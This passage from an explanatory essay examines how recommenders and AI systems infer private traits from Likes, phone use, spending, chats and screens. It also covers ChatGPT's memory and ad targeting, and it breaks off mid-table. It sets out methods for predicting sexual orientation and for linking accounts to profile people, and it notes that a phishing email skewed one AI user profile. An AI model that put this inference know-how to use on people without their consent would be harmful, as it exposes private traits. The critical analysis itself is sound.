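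Beyond that point, extra viewing made little difference, which surprised the researchers. Their explanation is that the heaviest viewers were often several people sharing a television. The household that was recommended *Life in the E.R.* was also recommended *Spider-Man*, because it had watched *Power Rangers* and two superhero series, and *So You Think You Can Dance*, because it had watched *Judge Judy* and *Hell's Kitchen*. The study calls this household "a single user", but it seems more likely to be a family than one person with broad tastes, and the embedding may describe every member poorly.

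Popular programmes were also far easier to predict than obscure ones, and Netflix's training method favours popular titles. To teach the model what viewers don't want, the company adds random titles as examples of rejection. A title that few people have seen appears much more often as a random rejection than as a success, so its score falls. Wang and colleagues consider this useful, because otherwise a few chance plays could push a niche title up the page. But it also makes the model least reliable on the unusual tastes that distinguish a person from everyone else.

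Even a large amount of data from one person can mislead. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, point out that people often click to explore or compare things rather than because they have a settled preference. For example, someone who opens ten pages about vacuum cleaners probably wants only one.

### Learning from choices the system shaped

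People can only choose from what they notice. Wang and colleagues say that the first few titles in a Netflix row get the most attention, which produces *position bias*. Suppose two films are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who notice either one play it. If 80 of 100 visitors notice the film in the first slot and 20 notice the film in the tenth, the first gets 8 plays and the second gets 2. A model trained on these plays would estimate that the first film is four times as popular.

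The company can correct for this by dividing each film's plays by the share of visitors who noticed it. That gives 8/0.8 = 10 and 2/0.2 = 10, so the films score equally. The company could estimate those shares by swapping titles between slots at random. But the correction is unreliable for films that hardly anyone notices. If 1 visitor in 100 notices a film, a single accidental play counts as 100 plays.

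The extreme case is *exposure bias*, where a film that never appeared on Anna's screen gets the same zero in the table as one she saw and rejected.

These biases can reinforce themselves. Suppose Ben likes jazz and folk equally, but by chance six of his first ten songs are jazz. The service then makes 60 percent of its recommendations jazz. Ben accepts jazz and folk recommendations at the same rate, so 60 percent of what he plays next is jazz, and the data appear to confirm a preference he doesn't have. If the service recommends jazz even more often than he plays it, the imbalance grows. The forecast that Ben will mostly play jazz comes true only because the service mostly recommends jazz to him.

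The companies' papers describe several ways such a loop can form. Liu and colleagues say it is stronger for short videos than for long ones, because people scroll through short videos without choosing each one. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained repeatedly on pages produced by its own earlier versions may get worse. Yandex taught its new model which tracks are similar mainly by using 220 to 240 million pairs that the old recommender had served together. Another 20 million pairs came from listening logs. The old system's groupings therefore carried over into the new one. A play or skip typically influences the live model within 45 minutes, so new behaviour also enters the loop quickly.

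Recommenders can also broaden what people choose. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day experiment in which Spotify added a new source of podcast recommendations aimed at discovery. Listening outside people's usual habits rose by 5.4 percent. Listening to shows that were new to them, which is part of that total, rose by 14.3 percent. A service could also fill a few slots at random. Ben would get some songs he dislikes, but the service would find out that he likes folk as much as jazz.

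## Predicting private traits from ordinary behaviour

An embedding puts Anna close to people with similar habits, but none of its numbers stands for her age or her politics. To predict a particular trait, a company also needs *labels*, which are records of that trait for people it already knows about. A shop looking for pregnant customers could take its labels from women who have joined its baby club. Kosinski and colleagues mention a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers.

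The company turns everyone's traces into embeddings. It then uses the people with labels to fit a *regression*, a formula that multiplies each number in a person's embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The computer picks the weights that bring these totals closest to the known answers. The company can then apply the formula to anyone who has left traces.

Suppose each person has two numbers, C1 and C2, and the best formula for predicting age is 30 − 8 × C1 + 5 × C2. Ben's numbers are 0.5 and 0.2, so his predicted age is 30 − 4 + 1 = 27. Ben can't prevent this prediction by keeping his age private, because the weights, −8 and 5, come from people who did state theirs. For a yes-or-no trait, *logistic regression* calculates a similar weighted sum, z, and turns it into a probability using 1/(1 + e^−z). A sum of 0 gives 50 percent, and a sum of −2 gives about 12 percent.

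### The Facebook Likes study

Kosinski and colleagues applied this method to Facebook Likes in 2013, and much of the later research builds on their study. They used data from 58,466 American volunteers who joined through myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. Their table had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had Liked, such as bands, films and jokes. About 10 million of its 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3 percent, contained a Like.

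The researchers compressed each row to 100 numbers using singular-value decomposition, a form of matrix factorisation that counts empty cells as much as full ones. They used only 30 numbers for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation because they had labels for fewer people. A formula with many weights tends to pick up chance patterns when it is fitted to data from few people.

They tested the formulas with *tenfold cross-validation*. They split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine of them and predicted the traits of the tenth, then repeated this for each of the other groups. This way, they never tested a formula on people whose answers they had used to fit it.

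| Prediction | Source of the labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Researchers looked at profile pictures | 0.95 |
| Male or female | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | "Interested in" field on the profile | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight (women) | "Interested in" field on the profile | 0.75 |
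| Parents separated before the user was 21 | Survey | 0.60 |

The AUC for relationship status and for smoking, drinking and drug use was between 0.65 and 0.73. Likes predicted parental separation not much better than guessing, though it is surprising that they predicted it at all.

Among the traits measured as quantities, age was the easiest to predict, with a correlation of r = 0.75 between predicted and actual values. The correlation was 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life, so the predictions explained about 3 percent of the variation in satisfaction. The researchers suggest that people's answers about their satisfaction depend partly on their mood that day, while Likes build up over years.

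The researchers also predicted the *Big Five*, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). The predictions were most accurate for openness (r = 0.43). This is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they take the same test twice, so the researchers concluded that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. But the test had only 20 questions for all five traits, and a retest correlation of 0.50 is low, which makes it easy to match. For most of the other traits, the predictions' accuracy was about half the test's retest correlation.

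Some of the most predictive Likes make sense, such as "Science" for high intelligence, but others have no obvious connection with the trait, such as "Curly Fries", also for high intelligence. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model mostly used popular pages, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*, which are weak clues individually but add up. For example, if 4.3 percent of men are gay and a man has Liked five pages that each double the odds, his probability rises to 59 percent, assuming the clues are independent. Avoiding gay pages therefore doesn't necessarily keep a man's orientation private.

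The researchers also varied the number of Likes used for each prediction, in a sample of 500 people who had at least 300 each. Predictions from a single random Like were somewhat better than guessing, and each further Like helped less than the one before. A company therefore doesn't need a huge file on someone to predict better than chance, but it can't expect to reach certainty by collecting more Likes.

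### What an AUC of 0.88 means for one man

Suppose a company applies the model for men to 10,000 male users, of whom 4.3 percent are gay, as in the study's sample, and flags as gay every man who scores above a chosen cut-off. Kosinski and colleagues report the AUC but not the errors at any particular cut-off. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off with a *sensitivity* of 80 percent (it flags 80 percent of the gay men) and a *specificity* of 80 percent (it leaves out 80 percent of the straight men).

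| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 344 | 86 | 430 |
| Straight | 1,914 | 7,656 | 9,570 |
| Total | 2,258 | 7,742 | 10,000 |

Only 344 of the 2,258 flags, about 15 percent, are right. As with the cruise bookings, this is because one group is much larger, with straight men outnumbering gay men by 22 to 1.

The company could set a stricter cut-off. If it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the straight men, the same bell curves imply that it would find about a quarter of the gay men. It would flag 109 gay men and 96 straight men, so slightly more than half of its flags would be correct, and it would miss the other 321 gay men.

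A trait's prevalence can matter more than the model's AUC. The model for party has a lower AUC, 0.85, but by the same reasoning, about 77 percent of its guesses would be right in a population split evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

Gay men are still three and a half times as common in the flagged group as among all the men, which may be enough for an advertiser. But Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life.

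The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. Some men who had written that they were interested in women were presumably gay, so a few of the "false" flags might be correct. A bigger problem is that every man labelled gay had said so on his Facebook profile. The study therefore can't show how well the model works on men who hide their orientation, the group an accurate prediction could harm most. These men may Like different pages, perhaps deliberately.

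### Phones, bank accounts and locations

People Like a page partly to tell their friends something about themselves, but their friends don't see most of what a phone or bank records. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, describe two opposite predictions. Spending might reveal more about people than Likes do, because they do much of it in private, or it might reveal less, because they don't choose their groceries to express who they are.

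Phone use predicts some traits about as well as Likes do. *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) used about 25 million events recorded on 624 volunteers' phones over 30 days. Its models predicted extraversion with r = 0.37, conscientiousness with 0.31 and openness with 0.29, but failed for agreeableness (0.05). For emotional stability, they could predict only two narrower components, carefreeness and self-consciousness.

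Calls and messages were the most useful data overall, and the model tended to predict higher extraversion for people who made more calls. It also predicted a greater love of order for people whose phones were, on average, more than 60 percent charged when they unplugged them.

Spending predicted traits less accurately. Gladstone and colleagues combined two million transactions from a British money-management app with questionnaires from 2,193 of its users. The correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores averaged only 0.15 for the Big Five. It was 0.33 for materialism, which is unsurprising because that trait largely concerns wanting to buy things.

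The researchers also tried predicting the traits from age and gender alone, which few similar studies seem to do. The average correlation across the Big Five, materialism and self-control was 0.11 for age and gender, 0.19 for spending, and 0.20 for all of them combined. Age and gender added almost nothing to spending, probably because purchases already reveal them. Some of the apparent insight into personality may therefore come from inferring age and gender.

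Research on location data provides the clearest example of how small studies can mislead. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used people's movements to predict whether they had at least mild symptoms of depression or none. The labels came from short surveys in a mood-tracking app. The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students at one university, in line with earlier research, but only 0.57 among 5,262 users across the United States.

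The researchers fitted new weights to each sample, so the low accuracy in the large sample didn't come from applying a model trained on students to everyone else. The large sample contained little predictive signal. A possible partial explanation is that students lead similar lives, so a student who stays at home stands out, whereas a retired person in the countryside who does the same may be perfectly well. If that were the full explanation, separate models for similar people, such as city dwellers aged 26 to 35, should have recovered the accuracy, but they averaged 0.52.

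The student result may have been partly luck. It fell to 0.72 when the researchers added step counts and demographic data, which suggests that 57 people were too few to fit a stable model.

### What the studies show together

Three *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, have measured how strongly digital data correlates with personality. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) combined 21 studies and found correlations of 0.35 for extraversion and 0.23 to 0.25 for the other traits. *Digital data and personality* (2024) covered 42 studies of many kinds of data and found an overall correlation of 0.30.

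The newest estimate is lower. In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies of personality prediction and personality-based advertising. They concluded that digital traces predict only about 5 percent of the variation in personality, a correlation of about 0.22. Reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous a study was, not on the type of model or data.

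An early Facebook study shows how weak methods can produce impressive results. *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) describes how the researchers took more than 160 features from the profiles of 167 people. They found 74 that correlated significantly with at least one of the Big Five personality traits, including a correlation between surname length and neuroticism. They then used these 74 features to predict the traits.

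"Significantly" here means that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 5 percent of the time. But each feature was tested against five traits. If the tests were independent, about 23 percent of useless features would pass at least one, or about 36 out of 160, so around half of the 74 could be flukes. Cross-validation doesn't fix this if researchers choose the features using everyone's data before splitting people into groups, because the test group's data has already influenced the choice.

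Meta-analyses can inherit such problems or add to them. Marengo and colleagues used the best-performing model from each phone study or, if a study had no model, usually its strongest single correlation. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates raises the average, but they also counted some unreported results as zero, which lowers it.

Therefore, 5 percent is probably the best guide to what these methods achieve in research. Large platforms may do better because they have more labels and more kinds of data than most academics, but the diminishing returns from extra Likes are a reason not to expect a huge improvement. The 5 percent is an average over personality traits. Age and gender, which companies also want to know, are much easier to predict from Likes.

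### Volunteers and their answers

The people in these studies are unusual at least in having agreed to take part. The Facebook sample was 62 percent female, with an average age of about 26. People who enjoy taking personality tests on Facebook may also use Likes more expressively than others do.

A phone study shows how much this selection can matter. Khwaja, Vaid and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad*, recorded three weeks of phone use by people in Britain, Spain, Colombia, Peru and Chile. Of the 545 who finished, only 166 had data complete enough to use. Some phones lacked the right sensors, but the gaps in location, noise and call data arose mainly because people had chosen not to share them. The personality models were therefore trained on people who were relatively relaxed about privacy. A company that used them to profile more guarded customers would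 have to assume that those customers behave the same way.

Most personality labels are self-reports, which creates a separate problem. If someone who wants to appear cultured Likes several theatres and then gives cultured answers on a questionnaire, the correlation between Likes and questionnaire scores rises whether or not the person ever goes to the theatre. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why Likes predicted personality better than spending did, though differences between the samples and questionnaires could also be responsible.

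Poor questionnaires, by contrast, make the models look worse than they are. Gladstone and colleagues used only two questions for each of the Big Five traits, and answers to the two agreeableness questions were only weakly correlated. When the researchers adjusted for this kind of noise, their average correlation for the Big Five rose from 0.15 to 0.21. The higher figure estimates how well spending would predict scores on a perfectly reliable questionnaire, but it doesn't correct for people who consistently misjudge themselves.

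Bleidorn and Hopwood also object that the models may not distinguish the traits from one another. In the Likes study, liking Hello Kitty predicted high openness, but also low conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Predictions based on the same clues tend to be correlated even if the traits are not. In a later study of the language in Facebook posts, the average correlation between different predicted traits was 0.29, compared with 0.19 between the same people's questionnaire scores. A company that treated five predicted traits as separate facts about a customer could therefore be counting some of the same information more than once.

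*Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) reports that the field's success is still hard to judge, despite hundreds of published studies. Researchers check their models in very different ways, and a high correlation with a questionnaire is only one of the checks a psychologist would want.

### Other countries, later years and new platforms

Cross-validation tests a model on people from the same sample who were left out of its training. A company that uses the model in another country, or five years later, also needs to test it on people from that country or time.

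Khwaja and colleagues tested personality predictions across countries. When models were tested in a country that had supplied none of their training data, their accuracy ranged from 63 percent for agreeableness to 71 percent for extraversion. Using data from the same country improved accuracy by 3 to 7 percent for three of the five traits. Balancing the data by age or gender, or building separate models for men and women, improved it by up to 17 percent. The models therefore worked fairly well in new countries, and the mix of people in the training data seemed to matter more than which country they came from. But with about 33 people per country, differences of a few percent could easily be due to chance.

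Some loss is to be expected, because the same trait can lead to different behaviour in different places. Khwaja and colleagues cite research in which extraverted Americans had more social contact than introverted ones, while in Germany none of the Big Five significantly predicted how much social contact people had. A model trained on Americans to infer extraversion from the number of phone calls might therefore misjudge Germans.

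In *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, Marengo and Settanni (2024) gave 601 Italian Facebook users a personality test in 2018 and compared the results with their Likes from each of the previous ten years. Most of the correlations were about as strong for old Likes as for new ones. The main exception was openness, which correlated more strongly with recent Likes. This suggests that old Likes don't quickly become useless for predicting personality, but the researchers measured personality only once and didn't test whether a model built on one year's data works in another year.

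The correlations were also small. The strongest average correlation was −0.15, between conscientiousness and Likes for musicians and other entertainers. Conscientious people also Liked fewer pages in general, with the same correlation of −0.15, so much of what lasted for ten years may have been a habit of Liking fewer pages rather than a particular taste.

The behaviour that reveals a trait can change even when the trait doesn't. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) found this in a related task, simulating how groups of people make privacy choices. Descriptions based on people's behaviour in 2014 were out of date nine years later, because technology and data-sharing habits had changed, but descriptions based on their attitudes still worked well. Likes probably become outdated in a similar way. In 2013, Liking "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" was a good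 predictor that a man was straight, but a model that puts weight on it is of little use once people stop Liking pages of that sort.

Predicting traits on a new platform is harder still, because a company can't apply a formula for Likes to bank records or searches, which contain different variables. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares chatbot conversations, searches and video histories from the same people, and describes how the clues to their identity differ between the three.

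The company can get around this if it can link the accounts. Suppose a shop knows the ages of 5,000 customers from a survey and can match them by email address to their records on a video service. It can then fit a new formula that predicts age from the videos people watch, and apply it to millions of viewers who never answered the survey. It can refit the formula every year as habits change, provided some people keep answering.

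## Profiles written by language models

A shop that predicts age with a formula needs data from customers who have told it their age, but a large language model can estimate age without that data. Someone can paste in a month of Anna's emails and ask how old she probably is, what worries her and what she may buy next. The model can answer because it has learned from a large amount of text what different kinds of people tend to write. Its answers are in sentences, which people can read and any other program that accepts text can use.

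*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes how methods for identifying people's values in text have changed. Researchers first searched for words on a list, and later trained models on labelled examples. Now they can give a language model the psychologists' definition of a value, such as security or achievement, and the model's labels come close to those of human readers.

Koo and colleagues' system reads chats exported from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. For each conversation, a language model rates how strongly the person expresses each of ten values, from 1 to 5, or marks the value as having no evidence. In early trials without the no-evidence option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up.

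Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs and, before seeing any results, wrote down how they thought their values differed between relationships. The system's answers agreed with theirs more often than chance. The ratings also helped identify whom a conversation was with, at twice the odds of a random guess. For someone with four chats, that would mean being right 40 percent of the time instead of 25. These effects are modest, but they suggest that a profile built from Anna's messages to her boss may not describe how she is with her mother.

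### How a General User Model works

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that profiles people from whatever is on their screens. The system stores *propositions*, sentences about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

First, when the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot. A model that can read images turns the screenshot into an *observation*, a transcript with a description of what the user did.

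The system then runs a privacy *audit*. It searches its existing propositions for any that suggest what the user keeps private, then prompts a language model to identify what kind of data the observation contains, whom it concerns and whether it belongs in the profile. For example, the audit should block a banking password typed by a professor who discusses money only with his spouse. The audit attempts to automate *contextual integrity*, the view that an information flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

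If the observation passes, the model writes its reasoning, then a proposition, then a confidence. A wedding invitation on the screen might produce "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, and "User needs to buy or rent a suit" with 0.4. The model writes each confidence as a number from 1 to 10, which the program rescales. The number isn't calculated from other people's records, as it would be in a logistic regression.

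The system then *retrieves* older propositions on the same subject. It runs a keyword search, avoids picking results that repeat each other, and uses a language model to classify each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition.

The search ranks older propositions lower by multiplying each one's relevance by e^(−2 × α × age in days), where α is a decay score that the language model assigned when it wrote the proposition. With an α of 0.1, a proposition keeps 82 percent of its relevance after a day and 25 percent after a week. With an α of 1, it keeps only 14 percent after a day.

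The paper contradicts itself about these scores. It describes "Author is a Ph.D. student", which it scores 1.0, as decaying slowly, but in its formula a score of 1.0 gives the fastest decay. Another example, a regular habit scored 1 out of 10, fits the formula better.

Finally, the model *revises* the profile. In one example, the profile already contains "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. The system then adds, also with a confidence of 6, that the user messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. This claim is stronger than either original, and two observations are weak evidence for full confidence in it. Revision can also lower a proposition's confidence. If it reaches zero, the system keeps the proposition but leaves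 it out of searches by default.

### What the accuracy figures mean

In the main test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails. Each judged ten propositions from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They rated 76 percent of the full system's propositions as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. The simpler versions scored 73 and 74 percent, so retrieval and revision made no clear difference to accuracy.

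The researchers argue that the full system is better because its confidences are more realistic. They measure this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

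The last column below shows what each version would have scored if it had given every proposition the same confidence, equal to the share that were correct. The final row comes from a second test, in which five people let the system watch their screens for five days.

| Test | Share correct | Brier score | Score with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
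| Emails, full system | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screens, full system | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The full system clearly beats the version without retrieval. But on emails it does only slightly better than labeling every proposition 76 percent likely to be true, and on screens it does worse than labeling every proposition 50 percent. The 76 percent label has the benefit of hindsight, since nobody knows in advance what share of the propositions will be correct. According to Shaikh and colleagues, most of the error comes from the system having too little confidence in true propositions. A low score therefore isn't a good reason to reject a proposition, though a high score may be a good reason to trust one.

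The 100 percent figure also calls for caution because it must rest on few propositions. Participants judged only 180 from the full system, spread across the range of confidence. If 20 of those were in the highest confidence group, for instance, a true error rate of 14 percent would still produce a perfect result about one time in twenty.

Some propositions were also easy to get right, such as that the user "values their privacy and is interested in how their personal information is used", which most people would accept about themselves. Having participants also judge propositions written about other participants would have shown how many of the correct ones were specific to the person. Because the participants decided what was correct, the test can't show that the system describes them more accurately than they could describe themselves.

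Others were more personal. In the screen test, the system wrote that one participant was unhappy with their job, and the participant marked this as correct.

Even after the audit, participants flagged 7 of the 180 propositions as privacy violations. A stranger can alter someone's profile by sending them an email. One person, who flagged three of the seven, explained that the system had taken a phishing email as evidence of their interests, with fairly high confidence.

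Shaikh and colleagues intend people to run such a model on their own computers or servers, and warn that companies could build one without users' consent for advertising or surveillance. Trust was already a problem in the study. The five people who shared their screens were connected to the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed the program otherwise.

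### Personas inferred from shopping

A language model has to guess more from clicks than from emails, because emails contain many direct statements. Chen and colleagues at JPMorganChase tried to infer the personalities of 46 people from their Amazon shopping sessions, with about 275 actions per person. They warned that people often click just to explore.

For each action, a language model lists what else the shopper could have chosen on the page and suggests beliefs that would explain the choice. For example, when a shopper chose a decorative air freshener, it suggested that the shopper "values subtle luxury". The system keeps up to 50 varied beliefs and writes seven different personas that could each explain them. It then averages their trait scores, giving more weight to personas with better evidence. When the evidence is weak, it moves the result towards the population average.

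The researchers compared the results with the shoppers' own Big Five scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| One persona, scored directly | 0.945 |
| Published population averages for everyone | 0.836 |
| Seven personas combined | 0.762 |
| This group's own averages for everyone | 0.662 |

Using a single persona was less accurate than ignoring the shopping data and giving everyone the published averages. Using seven personas was more accurate, but still worse than giving everyone this group's averages. A company couldn't use the group's averages without first collecting questionnaires, but the comparison shows how little the system learned about individuals. The average correlation between its predictions and the questionnaires was 0.10, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.26, so there may have been no real signal. Perla and colleagues' review found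 a correlation of about 0.22 for digital traces in general.

People who rated themselves as more emotionally stable tended to get lower predicted scores for emotional stability. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes in the language model, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. But someone who compares three bicycle lights may just want a good one. Averaging seven personas can cancel out random errors, but not a stereotype that all seven share.

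The inferred personas were more useful for predicting what people would do next. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, predicted the exact next action 25.7 percent of the time with an inferred persona, 19.1 percent with no persona, and 17.1 percent with a persona based on interviews and questionnaires.

Chen and colleagues advise against concluding that clicks reveal more about people than the people themselves do, because the inferred personas described particular shopping episodes while the other personas listed general traits, and episodes are more useful for guessing the next click. Their method cost about $79 per person at April 2026 prices, though they hadn't tried to make it cheaper.

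### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Chatbot companies are in a better position, because their users describe their lives in words. Many assistants now have a *memory*, a store of information from earlier chats that the model can use in later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored in memory about users, mostly in the United States and Europe. Eighty people requested their data from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and donated it. The files of 65 of them contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

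| Kind of entry | Share of all entries |
|---|---|
| Saved without an explicit request from the user | 96% |
| Personal data as EU law defines it | 28% |
| Specially protected data, such as health | 7% |
| Psychological information | 52% |

The 28 percent figure is a rough estimate because the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, label the entries, and it agreed with human readers only 74 percent of the time on a sample of 100. The figure is probably also too low, since EU law counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably covers nearly everything stored under someone's account.

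The "psychological information" in these entries was usually less intimate than the term suggests. In 73 percent of them it included a desire, a category that covers ordinary preferences and goals. But some entries were very personal, such as one that recorded a fear of failure over career decisions.

Dash and colleagues also found that, on average, 84 percent of the words in a memory appear in the user's history, which they report as 84 percent of memories being grounded in what users said. That history includes earlier memories that ChatGPT wrote. The overlap with only the user's messages in the same conversation is 63 percent. A memory can also share most of its words with a message and still be wrong, as it would be if ChatGPT recorded "my son is allergic to nuts" as "User is allergic to nuts".

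In the researchers' other, more informative check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77 percent of the entries directly or in other words. It rated 14 percent as logical inferences and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of that 9 percent may have come from uploaded files that it couldn't see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but not what the user said.

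So at most about a quarter of the entries were inferences. ChatGPT's memory consisted mostly of things people had told it, which helps explain why it was more accurate than Kroger's file on Hazem Salem.

### Temporary problems and lasting records

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share of unrequested entries, 95 percent, among 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They argue that this contradicts OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. But the documentation that Dash and colleagues quote also said ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. The 7 percent of entries with specially protected data are harder to defend, because OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user requested it.

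Zaman and Hoque classify 41 percent of their 7,051 entries as health disclosures, but that category includes a person's age or job. Only 135 entries, about 2 percent, concern stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or drug use.

More importantly, they found that ChatGPT turned passing problems into lasting descriptions. In one example, with the details changed for privacy, it stored that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A cough usually goes away, but the entry stays until someone removes it. Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that deleting the conversation may not remove the entry, because a memory can outlast the chat it came from.

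Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield, which would warn users about what a message reveals and suggest a safer wording. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They trained language models to imitate ChatGPT's memory so the tool could predict what ChatGPT would store. They report that more than 94 percent of the reworded questions kept the sensitive detail from being attributed to the user.

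The safer wording may also produce a less useful answer, since someone asking about their own symptoms often needs to mention their age and medical history. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the reworded questions scored only 0.38 to 0.59 against the originals, depending on the model. A company that receives several general questions about quitting cannabis from one account could still infer that the user is trying to quit.

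### From saved notes to background summaries

OpenAI has since replaced the system that both studies examined. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved individual notes during conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that combines information from many past chats into a profile. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, objected to that change. In June 2026, OpenAI released a more capable version of the background process, which updates the profile as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

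This could fix some of the outdated entries, but it also means the percentages from the older system no longer apply. No single message triggers a background summary, so researchers can't classify its contents as requested or unrequested in the same way. Combining many chats also gives the new system more opportunities to make real inferences, but neither study measured how many it makes.

Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, although OpenAI says the summary shows the "highlights" of the information ChatGPT has about them. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete that information. Kroger's customers, by contrast, have to file a legal request to see their profiles.

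### Advertising based on chats

Like ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have a memory, according to Dash and colleagues. OpenAI confirms on its pages that it also uses ChatGPT's memory to choose advertisements.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the first American tests began on 9 February. By August, advertising had also launched in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, though only those on the Free and Go plans get advertisements.

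A language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction for the advertising space, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Someone researching recipes might see an advertisement for meal kits. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company's help page, lists the information it can use:

| Information | Personalised ads off | Personalised ads on |
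|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | No | Yes, unless switched off separately |
| Earlier responses to advertisements | No | Yes |

Personalised advertisements weren't available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalisation begins.

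OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see chats or memories. It doesn't show advertisements to people it believes are under 18, and it predicts age from clues such as the topics people discuss and when they use ChatGPT.

OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health or politics. If Anna discusses her pregnancy in one chat and family cars in another, this rule should keep advertisements out of the pregnancy chat. But it only covers where advertisements appear, and the help page has no matching rule about which memories can influence the advertisements in the car chat.

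Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs for OpenAI to match with ChatGPT users, according to tests by the news site 404 Media summarised in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI told 404 Media that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target it, and that advertisers can't see who matched. A shop could therefore use its customer list to decide which people to reach, while OpenAI uses their conversations to decide when to show them the advertisement. Neither company would have to give the other its full profile of them.

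## Comparing the profile's accuracy with the person's own

Most people believe they are the best judges of their own behaviour. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday activities, such as reading and arguing. The participants rated how accurately people can judge how much they do each activity themselves, and how accurately they can judge how much someone they know well does it. They rated people as better judges of themselves for every activity except laughing, where the two ratings were almost the same.

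### Four days of recordings

Vazire and Mehl then tested this belief on 79 students. Each student rated from 1 to 7 how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew the student well, mostly friends, parents and partners, rated the student on the same scale. The student then wore a small audio recorder for four days. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, without the student knowing when, and research assistants noted what they could hear. Vazire and Mehl checked the ratings for watching TV, for example, against the share of recordings with a television on.

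The students and the people close to them were equally accurate, with an average correlation of 0.26 between ratings and recorded behaviour. A single friend did almost as well (0.23), so the result didn't depend on pooling several opinions. But the averages hide large differences between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Student's own rating | Ratings by others |
|---|---|---|
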